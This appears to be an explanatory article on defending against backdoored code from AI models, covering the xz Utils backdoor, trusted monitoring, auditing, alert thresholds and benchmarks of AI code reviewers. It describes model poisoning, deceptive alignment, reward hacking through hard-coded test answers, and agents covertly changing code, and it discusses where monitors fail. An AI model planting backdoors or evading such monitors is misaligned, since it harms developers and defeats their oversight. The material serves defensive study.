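# Trusted monitoring, upfront auditing and always-defer policies against backdoored code from AI models

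## Backdoored code and three ways to guard against it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour deliberately put into a program. The program passes its ordinary tests and works as expected until a condition its author chose is met, and then it does harm, for instance by letting a stranger log in. Anyone who runs other people's code takes some risk of this. AI models now write a good deal of code too, and developers who use a capable model's code take the same risk, because nobody can yet establish for certain that the model is honest.

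Researchers have published three defences for a developer in that position. A second model, which the developer has more reason to trust, can read every piece of code and score it for signs of a backdoor. People can closely inspect a sample of the capable model's work before relying on that model. Or the developer can use the second model's work instead of the capable model's. Each defence takes up people's time or lowers the quality of the software, and how much protection it provides depends on numbers a developer often has to guess.

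An accidental bug can do as much damage as a backdoor, but someone plants a backdoor deliberately. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an input leaves a flaw wherever their attention lapsed and doesn't try to hide it. Someone planting a backdoor chooses where to put it, picks a trigger that the tests won't set off, and may have an innocent explanation ready for a reviewer. So a team can be good at removing bugs and still be poor at catching backdoors. After finding a backdoor, a team also has to doubt everything else from the same author, as well as fix the flaw. Source code doesn't show intent, so a careful backdoor may look exactly like an accidental bug.

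### The xz Utils case

The best-documented recent example is the backdoor in xz Utils, which did not involve AI. xz Utils is a widely used set of compression tools for Linux, and other programs use its library, liblzma. On 29 March 2024, the developer Andres Freund told a public security mailing list that somebody had planted a backdoor in xz Utils, and he traced it to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

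The hidden code targeted the ssh server, the program that lets people log in to a machine remotely. The server does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts and manages services, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. The hidden code reached the server through this dependency and replaced a function that the server calls when it checks a user's key. Freund had not worked out what the replacement checked for. Since it ran before the server had established who was logging in, it probably gave an attacker access or a way to run commands.

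Most of the backdoor's code sat in the project's public repository, scrambled inside two compressed files in the test data folder, though no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The line that triggered the unpacking appeared only in the release archives, the packaged downloads, so even a careful reviewer of the public source would have missed it. The script took effect only during the build of a Debian or RPM package on 64-bit x86 Linux with the standard GNU compiler and linker. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to make the backdoor harder to investigate. The finished code also checked its environment when it ran and stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

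The backdoor came in through an account that the project trusted. The committer who added it had been working on the tool for several years, according to Rapid7's *Backdoored XZ Utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024), a security company's notice. Freund thought that either the committer was directly involved or somebody had badly compromised the committer's system. The second explanation looked less likely, because the committer had been discussing supposed fixes for the resulting errors on various mailing lists.

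Freund found the backdoor through its side effects, not through code review. Over some weeks he noticed that ssh logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time, and that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. A login attempt that normally failed in 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund first suspected that Debian's own package had been compromised. Version 5.6.1 already contained attempts to work around the valgrind errors, so a somewhat better-made backdoor might have left neither clue. Luckily, few distributions had adopted the two versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release systems. Because this backdoor was found through its own faults, its discovery doesn't show how many better-hidden ones are still in place.

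The official vulnerability record, which the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL reproduces in *CVE-2024-3094 (GCVE-0-2024-3094)*, classifies the case as "Embedded Malicious Code". This label means that someone planted the code deliberately, whereas most vulnerability records describe mistakes.

### Why an AI model might write a backdoor

One possible cause is poisoned training data. A model learns to write code from examples, many of them from the public internet, and an attacker who adds the right ones might teach it to write flawed code in certain situations and clean code in all others. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a backdoor inserted through data poisoning as an example of how a model might come to misbehave. "Backdoor" there means a behaviour of the model itself that appears only under a trigger, and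 writing bad code is one form it could take. Anthropic has mitigations against most such attacks but writes that it cannot definitively rule them out.

An employee or intruder with access to the training process could also tamper with the model directly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers this under a separate claim, that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals or habits its developers did not intend. An older model might also do the tampering, since developers use models to write and edit training data for later ones. Anthropic lists the poisoning of that data as a separate risk.

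A model can also become harmful without an attacker. Training rewards a model for results, and the model can learn something other than what its developers intended. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model learns during training to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers straight into the code, and then does the same for real users. Such a habit may also lead to different and worse behaviour elsewhere. Unwanted behaviour may survive from the first stage of training, or come from data that look harmless item by item but are misleading taken together. The most extreme case is what Anthropic calls deceptive alignment, where a model conceals its reasoning and deliberately produces harmless-looking work so that training never corrects it. Anthropic expects the training data to show signs of the cruder problems, but it cannot expect signs of deceptive alignment, which is hidden by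 definition.

People disagree about how seriously to take the last group, and the evidence is still thin. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulated high-stakes scenarios in which AI agents covertly changed code. Such experiments show that current models can behave this way in some circumstances, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview put vulnerabilities into code, it would most likely do so as a side effect, because the vulnerability helped it get past an obstacle in another task. The company had no evidence that the model would do this covertly. A vulnerability added for this reason falls between a bug and a backdoor, because the model may have added it knowingly, but not in order to hide it or use it later.

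A developer who checks code usually can't tell which of these causes is responsible, and often doesn't need to. The cause matters most because it affects how backdoors are spread across the model's work. If a rare trigger sets off the behaviour, the model's first few hundred pieces of code may be clean and a later one backdoored.

### Code backdoors in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes assessments of whether its models might, by their own actions, contribute to a catastrophe. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), set out nine pathways to catastrophic harm, the third of which was "Code Backdoors to Help Future Misaligned Models". Anthropic listed the same pathway in its assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April.

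On this pathway, a current model first leaves vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems that later models can find fairly easily and the staff can't. Then a later, misaligned model uses them to gain access it shouldn't have. Anthropic argues that this would be difficult. Its systems already have some vulnerabilities, so new ones would have to add a great deal to what an attacker could do. They would also have to be much easier for a later model to notice than for people. And a model would hardly need the help if it had to be vastly more capable to notice them. The company therefore expects that, to succeed, a model would need serious strategic thinking or many attempts, along with considerable skill at not raising alarms.

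Anthropic lists three mitigating factors for this pathway and rates each "moderate": the model probably has no inclination to insert a backdoor, monitoring and code review might catch one, and ordinary network security limits what a backdoor can achieve. Anthropic also thinks that catching a relatively low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to prevent significant harm. It explains, when discussing the related danger of sabotaged safety research, that one catch would lead people to search for all the similar cases.

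That argument is fair if the model needs many attempts, because a defence that detects 20% of backdoors has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of twenty independent attempts. It is much weaker if a single well-placed backdoor is enough, as it nearly was in the xz Utils case, since the same defence would miss that backdoor 80% of the time. Much of the disagreement about how good a defence has to be is really about how many backdoors the model needs.

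Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" in October 2025 and again in April 2026, though in April it added that the risk was higher than for previous models. In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the company had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It still believed that its arguments likely supported a lower rating. The rating was still "low" on 22 September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

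That word is little help to a team deciding whether to accept a particular code change. The rating covers catastrophic harm from misalignment through all pathways combined, and it is the developer's judgement of its own models. It isn't based on a numerical estimate; in 2025 the company wrote that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. The bar for "catastrophic" is also high, and a backdoor that only ruined one company's product would fall well short of it. The April assessment gave priority to actions that would greatly raise the likelihood of later disaster, for example by half or more, and it left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

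### Trusted models, untrusted models and the three defences

An untrusted model is a capable AI model that might write harmful code on purpose, so its users don't assume its code is safe. The model may be honest, but nobody can show that it is.

A trusted model is one that its users are confident will not deliberately cause harm. It is usually weaker than the untrusted model, and that weakness is part of why users trust it. Anthropic's case for Opus 4 relied on the model's unreliability at long, complex tasks and its inability to reliably cover its tracks, even when told to. Such arguments become weaker as models improve. A trusted model also still makes honest mistakes, probably more than the untrusted model does, and it can overlook a backdoor in code it didn't write.

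In trusted monitoring, the trusted model reads each piece of the untrusted model's code and gives it a suspicion score, which is higher when a backdoor seems more likely. The developer sets a threshold, and the system flags any code that scores above it. The developer decides separately what to do with flagged code, and might throw it away or have a person inspect it.

In upfront auditing, people carefully inspect a sample of the untrusted model's work with whatever tools they have, then use what they find to decide whether to rely on the model for the rest. If they do rely on it, the audit by itself does nothing more to stop backdoors that appear later.

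Deferring to trusted means using the trusted model's work in place of the untrusted model's. A developer can do this for individual pieces of code, such as those a monitor has flagged. An always-defer policy does this in every case it covers, whatever score a monitor gives. It might cover only the code that handles passwords, or all code.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has 10,000 coding tasks, and the untrusted model writes one code change for each. Ten of the changes contain a backdoor, but the company doesn't know how many do or which ones. The untrusted model completes 80% of the tasks correctly. The trusted model would complete 50% of the tasks correctly and plant no backdoors. These numbers are invented, and the backdoor rate of one in a thousand is not an estimate for any real model. Every later calculation with this company uses the same numbers.

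Safety here means how few backdoors from the untrusted model the company accepts. Usefulness is the share of tasks completed correctly under a given defence. With no defence at all the company accepts everything: usefulness is 80%, or 8,000 tasks, and all ten backdoors get in. (Backdoored changes pass their tests, so some may well count among the 8,000. Ten changes come to a tenth of a percentage point, too little to matter.)

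Both measures are rather crude. Safety counts only the untrusted model's backdoors, so an accidental security hole in the trusted model's code doesn't reduce it. It also weights every backdoor equally, though one in the login system could easily be worse than nine in a script that formats reports. Usefulness doesn't account for the hours people spend on inspection, which need a separate budget.

A monitor's detection rate, or recall, is the share of backdoored changes that it flags. If it flags seven of the ten, the detection rate is 70%. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags. With 9,990 harmless changes, a false alarm rate of only 1% means about a hundred false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are backdoored. Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate, but it can't lower the false alarm rate, because the monitor still flags everything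 it flagged before.

Safety and usefulness conflict because the same model produces both the good work and the backdoors. If the company deferred on all 10,000 tasks, it would accept no backdoors from the untrusted model, but usefulness would fall to 50%, a loss of 3,000 correctly completed tasks. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much harm ten backdoors would do.

Even if the company can't spot backdoors, it can choose a policy between never deferring and always deferring. If it defers on a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the tasks, its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.3*f* and it accepts 10 × (1 − *f*) backdoors on average. Deferring on half the tasks gives 65% usefulness and an average of five backdoors. A monitor is worth having only if it does better than this, which it can do by picking out backdoored changes more often than chance would. An audit has to be useful in another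 way, by helping the company determine whether it needs to give up any of the untrusted model's work.

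## Trusted monitoring: from a suspicion score to a decision

In trusted monitoring, the untrusted model submits a code change and the trusted model scores how suspicious it is. A change that scores below the threshold goes into the product. If the score is above the threshold, the system rejects the change, replaces it with the trusted model's code, or holds it until a person inspects it.

The score doesn't have to be a probability. A model that rates changes from 0 to 100 may give many harmless ones a 30, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a backdoor. The score is useful as long as backdoored changes tend to score higher than harmless ones. Some systems instead ask the model for a yes or a no, in which case the threshold depends on how cautious the model is told to be.

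The check can also run after the code has been merged. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify that an AI system is safe, distinguishes "runtime filtering", which blocks an action before it happens, from "catch-and-contain", which lets actions go ahead and shuts the system down if a bad one is found. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, checks its own code after the fact, as in catch-and-contain. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe its tool in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. A language model labels each change that staff have merged as benign or malicious and gives a reason, and a malicious label alerts a security engineer. Finding a backdoor after the merge can still prevent harm, since a backdoor does nothing until its trigger occurs, but the developer then has to withdraw every copy of the code.

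### What the monitor sees

Monitoring takes the least compute when the monitor sees only the lines that the change adds and removes. But much of what makes a line dangerous may be elsewhere, such as in a function it calls. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reviewing model at OpenAI caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code.

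More context isn't always necessary. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that, for leaked secrets such as passwords left in code, the contents of a single file could settle most false alarms, and that this approach removed about 76% of a set that customers had confirmed as false. But unlike a leaked password, a backdoor may be spread across several places. Part of the one in xz Utils was outside the public repository.

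Lamb and colleagues found that the model's verdicts were worse on very large changes, so the Datadog tool splits a large change into chunks, judges each one separately and keeps the most severe verdict. Each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 7% of harmless changes that are split into seven chunks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports an extreme case from a different task. One model that checked chains of reasoning for errors one step at a time flagged at least one step in about 82% of the chains that contained no error.

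Test results alone give a monitor little evidence, because a backdoor passes the ordinary tests by definition. Measurements taken during the tests might help more. Slow logins and memory errors led Freund to the xz backdoor, and a monitor with timings from before and after a change could check for similar slowdowns.

The developer also has to decide whether to show the monitor the untrusted model's explanation of its work. An explanation can clear up an odd-looking change, but it can also lead the monitor to accept a bad one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the coding agent Claude Code that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. The monitor did worse when Anthropic included both explanations and tool outputs. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked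 things that users had plainly asked for. This monitor judges commands and similar actions but not edits to files inside the project, so the results are only a loose guide to checking code.

### Setting the threshold

The invented company from the earlier example has 10,000 changes and ten backdoors. At one threshold, its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. A lower threshold raises these rates to 95% and 5%.

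| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Backdoors caught, on average | 8 | 9.5 |
| Backdoors accepted, on average | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmless changes flagged | about 100 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 7% | about 2% |
| Usefulness if people inspect every flag | 80% | 80% |
| Usefulness if the company discards flagged code | 79% | 76% |

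The last two rows assume that flagged changes are as likely as any others to complete their tasks. Inspection keeps usefulness at 80% because people release the harmless changes, but it takes up their working hours. Discarding flagged code needs no reviewers, but the company loses the harmless changes too. Using the trusted model's code instead would complete some of those tasks.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Both rates are zero when the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and 100% when it is so low that the monitor flags everything. A monitor that flagged changes at random would produce a straight diagonal between those two points. Deferring on a random half of the tasks is a point on that diagonal, since it avoids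 half of the backdoors and gives up half of the harmless work. A better monitor's curve rises steeply at the left and then flattens. In the company's case, the first percentage point of false alarms adds 80 points of detection, and the next four add only 15.

Researchers often summarize such a curve by the area under it. This area is a poor guide when backdoors are rare, because most of it comes from false alarm rates too high for any company to accept. A monitor can score well on this measure and still detect few backdoors at a 1% false alarm rate.

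The usable part of the curve depends on how many flags people have time to inspect. If the company's reviewers can inspect 50 changes, the false alarm rate has to stay at or below about 0.5%, however well the monitor would do at 5%. The company can rank the changes by score and inspect the top 50 without knowing how many backdoors there are.

If it has more time, it can work out the benefit of a lower threshold. The higher threshold in the table takes fewer than 14 inspections for each backdoor caught. Moving to the lower one adds about 400 inspections and catches 1.5 more backdoors, or roughly 270 inspections for each additional backdoor. That might be reasonable for the login system and absurd for a script that formats reports, so a single threshold for all code is probably a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google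 DeepMind, likewise recommends letting low-consequence actions through with little checking and saving the effort for those that are both consequential and hard to judge.

### Why most flags are false

A precision of 7% looks like the mark of a bad monitor, but this one is fairly good. It is 80 times as likely to flag a backdoored change as a harmless one. The trouble is that there are 999 harmless changes for every backdoored one. If *p* is the share of changes that contain a backdoor, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

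precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With *p* at 0.001, *D* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.01, 7.4% of flags are real. A perfect detection rate would raise that only to about 9%. With *D* still at 0.8, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be real.

People who build systems to detect computer break-ins faced this problem long ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a hypothetical network that produced a million log records a day, about twenty of them from break-ins. Even a detector that missed nothing needed a false alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only around 2% of alarms were real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them by then.

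PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, seems to have had this experience. The security company Chainguard reports that PyPI no longer uses its automated malware checks and that a replacement would need an "effectively zero" false alarm rate. The trade news site Dark Reading describes 200 alerts a week among 20,000 releases, the same 1% as in the invented company. It quotes a researcher who says a useful rate is around 0.01%, even if the scanner then misses some malicious packages.

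A developer that checks its own model's code may be able to tolerate more false alarms. Its reviewers would inspect 108 flagged changes to catch eight backdoors, whereas 108 changes picked at random would contain about 0.1 backdoors on average. The inspections are worthwhile if each takes an hour and a backdoor could ruin the company, but not if flags arrive faster than people can deal with them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

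### What people do with the flags

The table assumes that a person who inspects a backdoored change will recognise it, which is optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's requests to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

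These testers weren't working on their own projects, and nobody had told them that the request was suspicious. A reviewer who receives a flag with a reason attached should do much better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check over manual approval. Still, the decline within a session matters to anyone thinking of lowering a threshold. Suppose the company's reviewers recognise 70% of the backdoors when they have 108 flags to inspect, but only 55% when they have 509. Lowering the threshold would then add about 400 inspections and reduce the number of backdoors stopped from 5.6 to 5.2.

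A flag could also lead the developer to shut the untrusted model down. Shah and colleagues think this has serious downsides and requires a level of precision that will be hard to achieve with monitors. In most settings, they would respond even to an extremely confident flag with a detailed investigation instead. At 7% precision, a company that shut the model down at the first flag would almost certainly be reacting to a harmless change.

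### Hierarchical supervision

Shah and colleagues propose hierarchical supervision to keep monitoring affordable. A cheap monitor reads everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive and more capable one. The cheap monitor should have high recall but can have low precision, because the next stage can clear false alarms but does not review backdoors that the cheap monitor misses.

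When the second monitor reviews only what the first has flagged, the system's detection rate is the first monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of its catches that the second confirms. The false alarm rate is calculated the same way. A second stage therefore lowers both rates, and it is worth adding when it removes a far larger share of the false alarms than of the catches.

The monitor for Claude Code has two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two together. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms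 but also cleared about 11% of the oversteps the first stage had caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

A code monitor may not have the same rates, but they show how much a second stage can change. With the first stage alone, the invented company would have about 860 flags, about nine of them real. Adding the second stage would reduce the total to 48, about eight of them real, and raise precision from 1% to 17%.

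Both stages use the same model and the same material, but the second takes longer. This suits trusted monitoring. A more capable model might be a better second monitor, but its users might have less reason to trust it. Giving the model they already trust more time or better tools avoids that problem.

*From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes how Datadog added a second stage to its tool. A cheap model reads only the change, then a stronger one can also list earlier commits, open other files and look into the author's history. On 690 test changes, false alarms fell from 17 to none. A test of that size can't show that the true rate is zero. A monitor with a true rate of 0.4% could produce the same result, and it would raise about 40 false alarms in 10,000 changes.

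Such differences matter at Datadog's scale, where staff make nearly 10,000 changes a week. The false alarm rate of over 10% that Lamb and colleagues saw in early prototypes would have meant about a thousand false alarms weekly. The team reports getting the rate below 0.03%, or fewer than three a week, after six months of rewriting the model's instructions, excluding known safe patterns and adding examples. A few hundred test changes are too few to establish a rate that low, though the team also spent several months checking the tool's alerts on live changes.

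The second stage costs little on average because few cases reach it. For a software package of median size, Doutre and colleagues estimate 1.6 cents for the first stage and 17 cents for the second. They assume that 5% of packages reach the second stage, so the average total is about 2.5 cents per package.

A system can escalate the cases it is uncertain about instead of the most suspicious ones. *StepShield* (2026) tests a monitor whose first stage applies simple text-matching rules to each step an AI agent takes. The rules decide the clearly harmless and clearly bad steps, and only the uncertain ones, 25.8% of the total, go to a language model. That share stayed between 25.1% and 26.9% as the rate of bad behaviour varied from 1% to 20%. Because harmless work accounts for most of the cost, monitoring an honest model would cost a developer about as much as monitoring a dishonest one.

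*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also passes uncertain cases to a later stage, but defines them as those with scores nearest the median. Its first stage produces these scores with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Using the median would work badly for rare backdoors, because when one change in a thousand is backdoored, the median change is harmless and the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking.

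Human review can serve as the last and most expensive stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that automated monitors read everything and people review only selected cases, because reviewers who must look at every case give each one less scrutiny. It also recommends using the simplest mechanism that can settle each detection problem. For example, a fixed rule can check whether a change touches the login code, and the trusted model is better used to assess what the change does there.

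### When the scores lose their accuracy

The company's safety figure, two backdoors accepted out of ten, depends on the 80% detection rate. The company can estimate its false alarm rate from everyday work, since nearly all of it is harmless, but it can't estimate the detection rate that way because it doesn't know which changes are backdoored. The 80% has to come from test cases, such as backdoors planted for testing, and it applies to real backdoors only if the monitor scores them about as high as the test cases.

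A monitor may be less accurate in use than in tests. Shah and colleagues point out that a model is likely to behave well in situations that were common in its training, so a monitor matters most in rare or unfamiliar ones, where test results are least reliable. Accuracy can also fall when the code's author is trying to evade the monitor. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, describes trusted monitoring as useful but only partly effective against subtle backdoors.

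The company might not notice if the real detection rate were 40%. Six backdoors would get in instead of the expected two, but the number of flags would fall only from 108 to 104, so reviewers would have about the same workload and number of false alarms.

Misses may also be correlated. If all ten backdoors follow one design, the monitor might give them all high scores or all low ones. An average detection rate of 80% could then mean that it catches all ten 80% of the time and none of them the other 20%.

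For the same reason, a month in which the reviewers find nothing is hard to interpret. If the monitor detects 80% of backdoors and its misses are independent, its chance of missing all ten is about one in ten million, so the company could be nearly certain that there weren't ten backdoors in the code. But the reviewers would also find nothing if the monitor gave low scores to the kind of backdoor that was present.

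## How well AI reviewers find flaws planted in code

To check whether its monitor detects 80% of backdoors, the invented company would ideally mix backdoors written by a capable model into thousands of ordinary code changes and count how many of each the monitor flags. Many published tests use accidental bugs instead of deliberate backdoors, and most include too few harmless examples to estimate the false alarm rate precisely.

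*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. People inserted subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT, and CriticGPT caught more of them than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code did. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often than the contractors. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its results are now mostly of historical interest.

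### The Backdoor Code game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the monitor's task into a game called Backdoor Code. They took 225 competition-level Python problems, each with a correct solution, and asked a writing model to put a backdoor into the solution. The writer won if it met three conditions:

- The changed program still passed the problem's original hidden tests.
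- The program gave a wrong answer on one input, which the writer chose.
- The reviewing model did not flag the program.

The writer had up to five attempts to produce a backdoored program that passed the tests but gave the wrong answer on the chosen input. If all five failed, the writer lost without any reviewer seeing its code. Otherwise, the reviewer judged the program five times with the comments removed, and the majority verdict counted.

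Fourteen models played both roles against each other. They ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to the ChatGPT-4o of early 2025. Engels and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and gave each model one rating as a writer and another as a reviewer. If the reviewer's rating is *R* and the writer's is *W*, the reviewer's chance of winning is

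1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *R*)/400)).

A reviewer whose rating equals its opponent's wins 50% of the time. A reviewer rated 200 points higher wins about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%. The researchers fitted the ratings to the results of all the pairings, then compared each model's rating with its general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

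Reviewers had the easier job. Even the strongest writers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. But writing ratings rose steeply with general ability, while reviewing ratings rose only a little. This seems to be a problem for trusted monitoring, where a weaker model usually checks a stronger one.

The higher win rate is less worrying than it seems, because more capable models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to get past a reviewer. If the writer produces a working backdoor with probability *V*, and the reviewer misses a working backdoor with probability *M*, the writer wins with probability *V* × *M*. If *M* stays at 30% while *V* rises from 40% to 80%, the writer's win rate doubles from 12% to 24%, but the reviewer still detects 70% of the working backdoors. A company deciding how far to trust its monitor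 needs to know *M*. The gain from a higher *V* is also limited, because *V* can't exceed 100%, and current models can probably reach that on problems this short.

A bigger problem with using these results is that, as Engels and colleagues describe the game, the reviewer judged only programs that contained a working backdoor. A reviewer that flagged everything would have won every time, so a good rating could reflect either skill or a tendency to flag any code. This makes the weakest reviewers' success especially hard to interpret.

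The paper also notes that its backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. Each was in one short program, whereas a real attack can involve several files or interact with other software. The models also wrote backdoors because a prompt told them to, and the researchers thought training models to behave adversarially might be more realistic. So the game matches the company's situation in that AI models both write and look for backdoors, but the writer's motive and the code are different.

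Results also varied a good deal around these averages. One backdoor by ChatGPT-4o got past all but three of the reviewing models. If reviewers tend to miss the same backdoors, adding a second reviewer will help less than the average rates suggest.

### Blocking a change without finding its flaw

A monitor can flag a bad change for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested for this with MALPR-BENCH, a collection of 89 malicious and 50 benign pull requests (code changes proposed for review) from 44 projects. For each malicious pull request, the researchers decided in advance which flaw a reviewer should name and what evidence in the code would establish it. They scored separately whether the reviewer blocked the change and whether it gave the right explanation.

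"Malicious" is a strong word for most of these changes, which are closer to accidental bugs than to backdoors. Almost all of the flaws began as honest mistakes, and nobody designed them to fool a reviewer. Thirty-three of the changes are incomplete first attempts at security fixes, taken from project histories. Another 44 are real fixes from which the researchers removed a security check, and the remaining 12 contain previously unknown flaws in production code. Some of the flaws are severe, and one let an ordinary user take over an administrator's account.

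Two AI reviewers examined the twelve production cases: CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial product, and PRGuard, which Chen and colleagues built and ran with the model DeepSeek v4-pro for this test. Each blocked ten of the twelve. PRGuard correctly explained the flaw in all ten, but CodeRabbit did so in only four. In the other six, CodeRabbit objected to something else, and fixing that would not necessarily have removed the real flaw.

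This comparison favours PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard with GPT-5.5 discovered the twelve flaws, so the set excludes flaws that its method can't find. PRGuard's lead disappeared on the 19 other malicious changes that both tools reviewed. Each tool named the right flaw in 12 of them, while PRGuard blocked 12 and CodeRabbit blocked 14. The study is therefore weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer, but stronger evidence that the share of bad changes a reviewer blocks can overstate how many flaws it has found.

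A block for the wrong reason still keeps the flaw out if the developer discards all flagged code. If a person inspects the code instead, they may judge the reported problem minor and release the change. CodeRabbit blocked 77% of all 31 cases and named the right flaw in 52%, so with human inspection it would probably keep out between 52% and 77% of the flaws.

PRGuard with GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. It named the right flaw in 54 of 63 malicious changes but blocked only 43. None of the 63 had been used to develop PRGuard or were among its own discoveries. PRGuard blocks a change only if a separate step confirms the evidence, which works much like a high threshold. With DeepSeek, it named the right flaw in 52 and blocked 49. The GPT-5.5 version also wrongly blocked five of the 50 benign changes (10%), and the DeepSeek version wrongly blocked four (8%).

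Chen and colleagues also varied how much of the project the reviewer saw. On twelve changes whose flaw was a missing security check, a reviewer that saw only the changed lines blocked one with GPT-5.5 and none with DeepSeek. The full PRGuard system blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek. A missing check is hard to spot in the changed lines because none of them is wrong, so the reviewer has to learn from elsewhere that the check is needed.

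Access to the whole project did not always help AI reviewers find the flaw, although it had helped OpenAI's code reviewer. The researchers let an agent running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, explore the whole repository in three cases where the evidence of the flaw was in a similar but unconnected part of the code. The agent blocked the change in four of six runs but never identified the right flaw. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they cast doubt on whether more context alone is enough.

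When PRGuard reviewed 44 of the malicious changes a second time, it also changed its decision on whether to block eight of them when using GPT-5.5 and eleven when using DeepSeek. A monitor's score on a small test therefore depends partly on chance, even if the test cases and the model stay the same.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, uses deliberate backdoors. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors by hand to open-source server programs and then compiling the programs (translating their source code into instructions for the processor). AI agents received the compiled program and tools for taking it apart, but no source code. In most tasks the agent had to give the backdoor's location, so correctly guessing that one existed was not enough.

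It is unclear whether finding backdoors in compiled programs is easier or harder than the company's task. Compiling makes the search harder by removing most of the names and structure that make code readable. But the backdoors were not very sophisticated, and the team thought a skilled person could spot them relatively easily. A developer who has the source code would normally review that instead. Checking the compiled program is useful when it comes from a supplier, or when the source and the finished product may differ, as they did with xz Utils.

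In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3 Pro found 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the approach was not ready for production, and would expect a practical malware detector to have a false alarm rate below 0.001%.

Some of the misses were failures of judgement. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command. It decided that this was probably one of the program's normal features and moved on without checking where the command came from, a mistake that better search tools would not have prevented.

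The benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, highlights two models for their balance of detection and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a false alarm rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. Its true false alarm rate could be higher, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and some of those only test whether a model can use the tools. Quesma's results page for one model, *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, lists 99 runs in total. Even if a third of a model's 99 runs were on clean programs, raising no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%.

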